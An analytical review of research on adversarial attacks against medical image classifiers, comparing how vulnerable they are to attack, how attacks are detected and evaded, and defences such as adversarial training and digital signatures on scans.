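Ma and colleagues reported that medical classifiers are unusually easy to fool and that the attacks are unusually easy to detect. Whether easy detection makes up for easy attacks depends on what "especially vulnerable" means. The phrase can mean that smaller perturbations are enough to change a diagnosis, that the way hospitals work favours attackers, or that attackers can make more money in medicine.

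Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, based their argument mainly on how hospitals work and the money involved. They attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs, and white-box PGD cut the accuracy of all three to 0%. They did not compare these with classifiers for everyday photographs, so their experiments show that medical classifiers are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than others.

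The claim that medical models are especially vulnerable is still made, for example in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria microscopy that cites the standardised look of medical images as a reason. Li and colleagues use the same property to explain why attacks on scans are easier to detect.

### How small the perturbations are

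Ma and colleagues tried budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, the accuracy of their classifiers, in per cent, was as follows.

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03 | 93.99 | 87.62 |
| FGSM | 1.15 | 1.90 | 29.98 |
| BIM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| CW | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

They contrast this with photographs, where they say attacks often need more than 8/255. That figure comes from experiments by Kurakin and colleagues in which the attacker had to produce one particular wrong answer. With two diagnoses there is only one wrong answer, but with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a particular wrong answer is much harder to produce than an arbitrary one. When any wrong answer would do, AutoAttack fooled Lorenz and colleagues' ImageNet classifier almost every time at 0.5/255. AutoAttack is a stronger attack and the photographs were smaller,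 but the result suggests that much of the apparent gap comes from the attacker's goal.

Konz and Mazurowski provide better evidence. They gave every classifier two categories and still found that attacks typically did more damage to the medical classifiers. Medical models therefore seem more vulnerable, though probably by much less than the contrast between 1/255 and 8/255 implies.

A smaller perturbation helps the attacker mainly by leaving more room to evade a detector. It does little to hide the attack from people, who already could not see the perturbations Finlayson and colleagues made with a limit of 0.02, or about 5/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change pixels by 5/255 unnoticed, but needs only 0.5/255 to change the diagnosis, can use the rest to get past a detector.

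### Oversized networks and steep loss surfaces

Ma and colleagues think medical classifiers are easy to fool mainly because engineers use networks that are too large for simple medical tasks. To support this, they plotted the loss around individual images. They perturbed each image in two directions at once, one taken from the classifier's own gradient and the other from separately trained surrogates, and varied the size of each perturbation from 0 to 8/255. The loss rose extremely steeply around medical images but stayed flat around photographs.

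A steep loss surface does not by itself mean that a smaller perturbation will change the diagnosis, because the loss also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose the correct diagnosis scores 2 points above the alternative, and a perturbation moves it to 2 points below. The loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13. If the network multiplied all its scores by 10, its diagnoses would stay the same and the same perturbation would still overturn this one, but the loss would rise from almost 0 to 20.

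Ma and colleagues did not vary the size of the network, but Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) did in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained a plain five-layer network and four ResNets of increasing depth on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal cross-sections (OCT). All the networks were between 95% and 97.5% accurate on clean images. The table gives their percentage accuracy under PGD. The perturbation budgets appear to be in brightness levels.

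| Network | Chest X-ray, 1/255 | Skin, 0.1/255 | OCT, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers | 88.4 | 92.6 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4 | 41.8 | 38.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 43.6 | 36.1 |

These are the budgets at which the most and least robust networks differed most, so the gaps are smaller at other budgets. Even so, the choice of network matters a great deal, since PGD defeats a ResNet-50 almost completely on chest X-rays while a five-layer network loses only 8 points.

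It is less clear that size is the reason. The five-layer network uses large filters, and its published description implies about 8.5 million weights. ResNet-8, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 usually have fewer than half a million each, yet they were much easier to fool. If the experiment used the usual versions, it suggests that the vulnerability comes from having many layers, or from some other feature of ResNets, rather than from having too many weights.

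Konz and Mazurowski look for the cause in the images instead. They study label sharpness, which is high when very similar images have different labels. They prove that, with enough training images and under certain smoothness assumptions, the largest perturbation that a classifier is guaranteed to withstand shrinks as label sharpness grows. A real network may withstand more than this. Across their eleven sets of images, the correlation between label sharpness and the damage done by FGSM at 1/255 ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, depending on the network. For ResNet-50 it was 0.55, so label sharpness accounts for about 30% of the variation in damage. They measured damage as a rise in loss, so differences in confidence could also affect these figures.

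Nobody appears to have run a feature-space detector on the five-layer network. Doing so would help show whether sensitive features are what makes ordinary attacks easy to detect. If they are, the detector should do worse on that network.

### What a detector changes

A detector can stop someone from acting on a wrong diagnosis, but the classifier remains just as easy to fool. Detection works well when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. Ma and colleagues expect little harm even without a detector when medical experts are involved, because an expert who reads the scan sees nothing unusual and can diagnose it normally. A detector is therefore most valuable where no expert reads the scan. Finlayson and colleagues note that in April 2018 US regulators approved the first image-analysis system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician.

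They also list several features of medicine that favour attackers. A detector helps with some of them and not with others.

| Feature of medicine | Why it favours the attacker | What a detector changes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts often disagree about a diagnosis | In a borderline case, a reviewer cannot tell an attack from an honest error | Helps, because it looks for traces of the perturbation and not for a wrong diagnosis |
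| Scans carry personal features, much like fingerprints | A hospital can catch a swapped scan, but a perturbed scan still matches the patient | Helps, by covering the case that identity checks miss |
| Most classifiers adapt one of a few public networks | An attacker can easily build a surrogate | Helps less, because some detectors miss attacks computed on surrogates |
| Hospital software is slow and expensive to update | Known weaknesses persist for years | Does not help, because an outdated detector would also stay in use |

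Easy detection affects the financial motive for attacks less than it affects the other parts of the claim. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a classifier confirms the need for it, and a dermatologist who perturbs borderline photographs to get that confirmation. A detector would make this riskier for a dermatologist who used an ordinary attack. But the fraud would still offer money that could pay for an adaptive attack, and Yao and colleagues have published the code for theirs.

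Who runs the detector also matters. In another of Finlayson and colleagues' examples, the attacker is the insurer, which perturbs photographs of mildly diseased eyes to avoid paying for surgery. If the insurer also ran the detector, it could ignore the alarms.

### Features that are easy to move

Yao and colleagues call the sensitivity of medical features a "double-edged sword". It makes ordinary attacks easy to spot, but it also lets an adaptive attacker shift the features back to normal.

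A simplified example with a single feature shows how the two effects are connected. Suppose the feature averages 0 in clean healthy scans and 6 in clean diseased scans, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the diagnosis changes at 3. An ordinary attack on a healthy scan pushes the feature up as far as the perturbation budget allows. An adaptive attack stops at 6 if the budget lets it get that far.

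| Farthest the budget can move the feature | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Wrong diagnosis, 14 standard deviations past the diseased centre | Wrong diagnosis, exactly at the centre |
| 4 | Wrong diagnosis, 2 short of the centre | The same |
| 2 | Correct diagnosis | The same |

In this example, whenever an ordinary attack overshoots the normal range, the attacker could have stopped inside it, so easy detection of ordinary attacks is a sign that an adaptive attack would work. A real network has many features in many layers, and an attacker who can push all of them outwards may not be able to bring them all to normal values at once. Experiments are needed to find out whether attackers can do this.

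Yao and colleagues' attack adds a second term to the usual loss $J$:

$$J_{\text{final}} = J + \sum_{l} \frac{\lambda_l}{2}\,(f_l - \mu_l)^T\, \Sigma_l^{-1}\, (f_l - \mu_l)$$

$f_l$ lists the scan's features at layer $l$, $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$ are the centre and spread of the best-matching cluster of clean scans with the diagnosis the attacker wants, and $\lambda_l$ is a weight. The added term is a squared Mahalanobis distance, so the attack works almost directly on the quantity the Mahalanobis detector measures. This detector is therefore a good test of how freely the attacker can move the features.

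In the earlier comparison, the attack cut this detector's AUC to 0% on chest X-rays at 1/256, but only to 82.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/256. Most of the attacked photographs were still farther from the centre than clean ones.

The neural network detector shows a similar contrast. Kernel density is the exception, with an AUC that fell further on photographs than on X-rays. It measures closeness to individual training images, but the attack targets the centre of a cluster, where there may be few actual X-rays. Sensitive features evidently do not make it easier to evade every kind of detector.

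The very low AUCs also make the attack on X-rays look harder to detect than it was. If a defender knew this attack was coming and reversed the output of every detector with an AUC below 50%, the five detectors' average AUC would be about 75% on X-rays, compared with 77% on photographs at 8/256 and 75% at 16/256. By that measure, the attack was about as detectable on X-rays as on photographs, though it used a far smaller budget on X-rays.

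The comparison has the usual confounds of image size and number of categories, but it still gives good reason not to count easy detection in favour of medical classifiers. Their sensitivity makes careless attacks easier to detect, and it probably also helps careful attackers.

### Making the features less sensitive

If sensitive features cause both the vulnerability and the easy detection, making them less sensitive should reduce both. Yao and colleagues draw this conclusion and call for more robust medical models. In the one-feature example, however, cutting the attacker's reach from 20 to 4 would leave the diagnosis wrong and remove the overshoot that made the attack detectable. Reducing sensitivity only partly could therefore make ordinary attacks harder to detect without stopping them.

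Li and colleagues' results do not show this. With semi-supervised adversarial training, far fewer attacks succeeded, and the detector did better on those that remained. Perhaps adversarial training also draws the clean scans closer together, so a smaller shift stands out. Their training used perturbations of at most 0.003, or about 0.8/255, and most of the protection was gone when perturbations reached about 2.6/255.

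Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean scans, but the size of the drop varies widely between studies. Li and colleagues' error counts imply that their classifier misread 8.7% of clean scans after semi-supervised adversarial training and 8.0% after ordinary training. In Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on clean X-rays fell from 96.9% to 89.9%, and that of a ResNet-8 on clean OCT scans fell from 95.5% to 78.1%.

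*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant loss of diagnostic AUC on X-rays when the training set is large and the network keeps separate batch normalisation averages for clean and adversarial images. Batch normalisation is a common step that rescales a network's activations using averages from the training images. The result is encouraging, but a hospital does not know whether an image is clean or adversarial, so accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack need to be measured with the same set of averages.

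More robust features seem to make adversarial perturbations harder to hide. Levy and colleagues could not evade Li and colleagues' combined system with the simple method that had defeated Li and Zhu's detector, and they attributed this to the adversarial training. Their two-stage attack still made the system fail on more than four in five scans.

### Protecting the image instead

Levy and colleagues recommend keeping attackers away from the images. A self-driving car has to use whatever its camera records, but a hospital controls a scan from the moment the scanner produces it. The hospital can encrypt network traffic, update its systems and limit who can open or change the files.

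Hospital networks are less closed than this suggests. Levy and colleagues themselves report that more than 500 healthcare organisations disclosed data breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people. Improvements may also be slow. Finlayson and colleagues point out that in 2013 most US hospitals still used a disease-coding system published in 1978, although a revised version had existed since 1990.

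Digital signatures offer protection even if an attacker gets into the network. They work in four steps:

1. The scanner computes a hash of the image file, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes by one level.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds. The result is the signature, which travels with the image.
3. Before analysing the image, the receiving computer decrypts the signature with a matching public key, which anyone may have.
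4. It computes the hash of the image it received and compares the two. If they differ, someone or something has changed the file since the scanner signed it.

An attacker can compute the hash of a perturbed scan but cannot produce a valid signature for it without the private key. An unusual disease or a new scanner causes no false alarms, because the signature check does not depend on what the image shows. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them.

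Finlayson and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which the scanner stores a hash of each image for later reference. Without a key, the stored hash needs protection, because an attacker who could replace both the image and the hash would leave no mismatch.

Cropping, compressing or converting a signed image changes the file, so the software that does this has to check the old signature and add a new one, which gives attackers another target. The classifier must also refuse unsigned images, or an attacker could delete the signature. That is difficult for a hospital with older scanners or with patients who bring scans from elsewhere.

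A signature shows only that the file has not changed since signing. If malicious software in the scanner perturbs the image first, the scanner signs the perturbed version and every later check succeeds. The checks also succeed if someone tampers with what the scanner captures. Finlayson and colleagues describe an eye doctor who sticks a small printed pattern to the camera lens so that a classifier run by another company finds disease in every patient. They tested such patterns by adding them to images digitally. The accuracy of all three classifiers fell to 0.3% or less when they had the classifiers' weights, and to below 10% when they computed the patterns on a surrogate model.

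These patterns are easy to see, so they would work only where nobody looks at the image. A detector that examines the image's content could in principle catch them, whether or not the image is signed. But the medical detection studies tested faint perturbations spread over the whole image, so their results may not apply to a conspicuous patch in one place.
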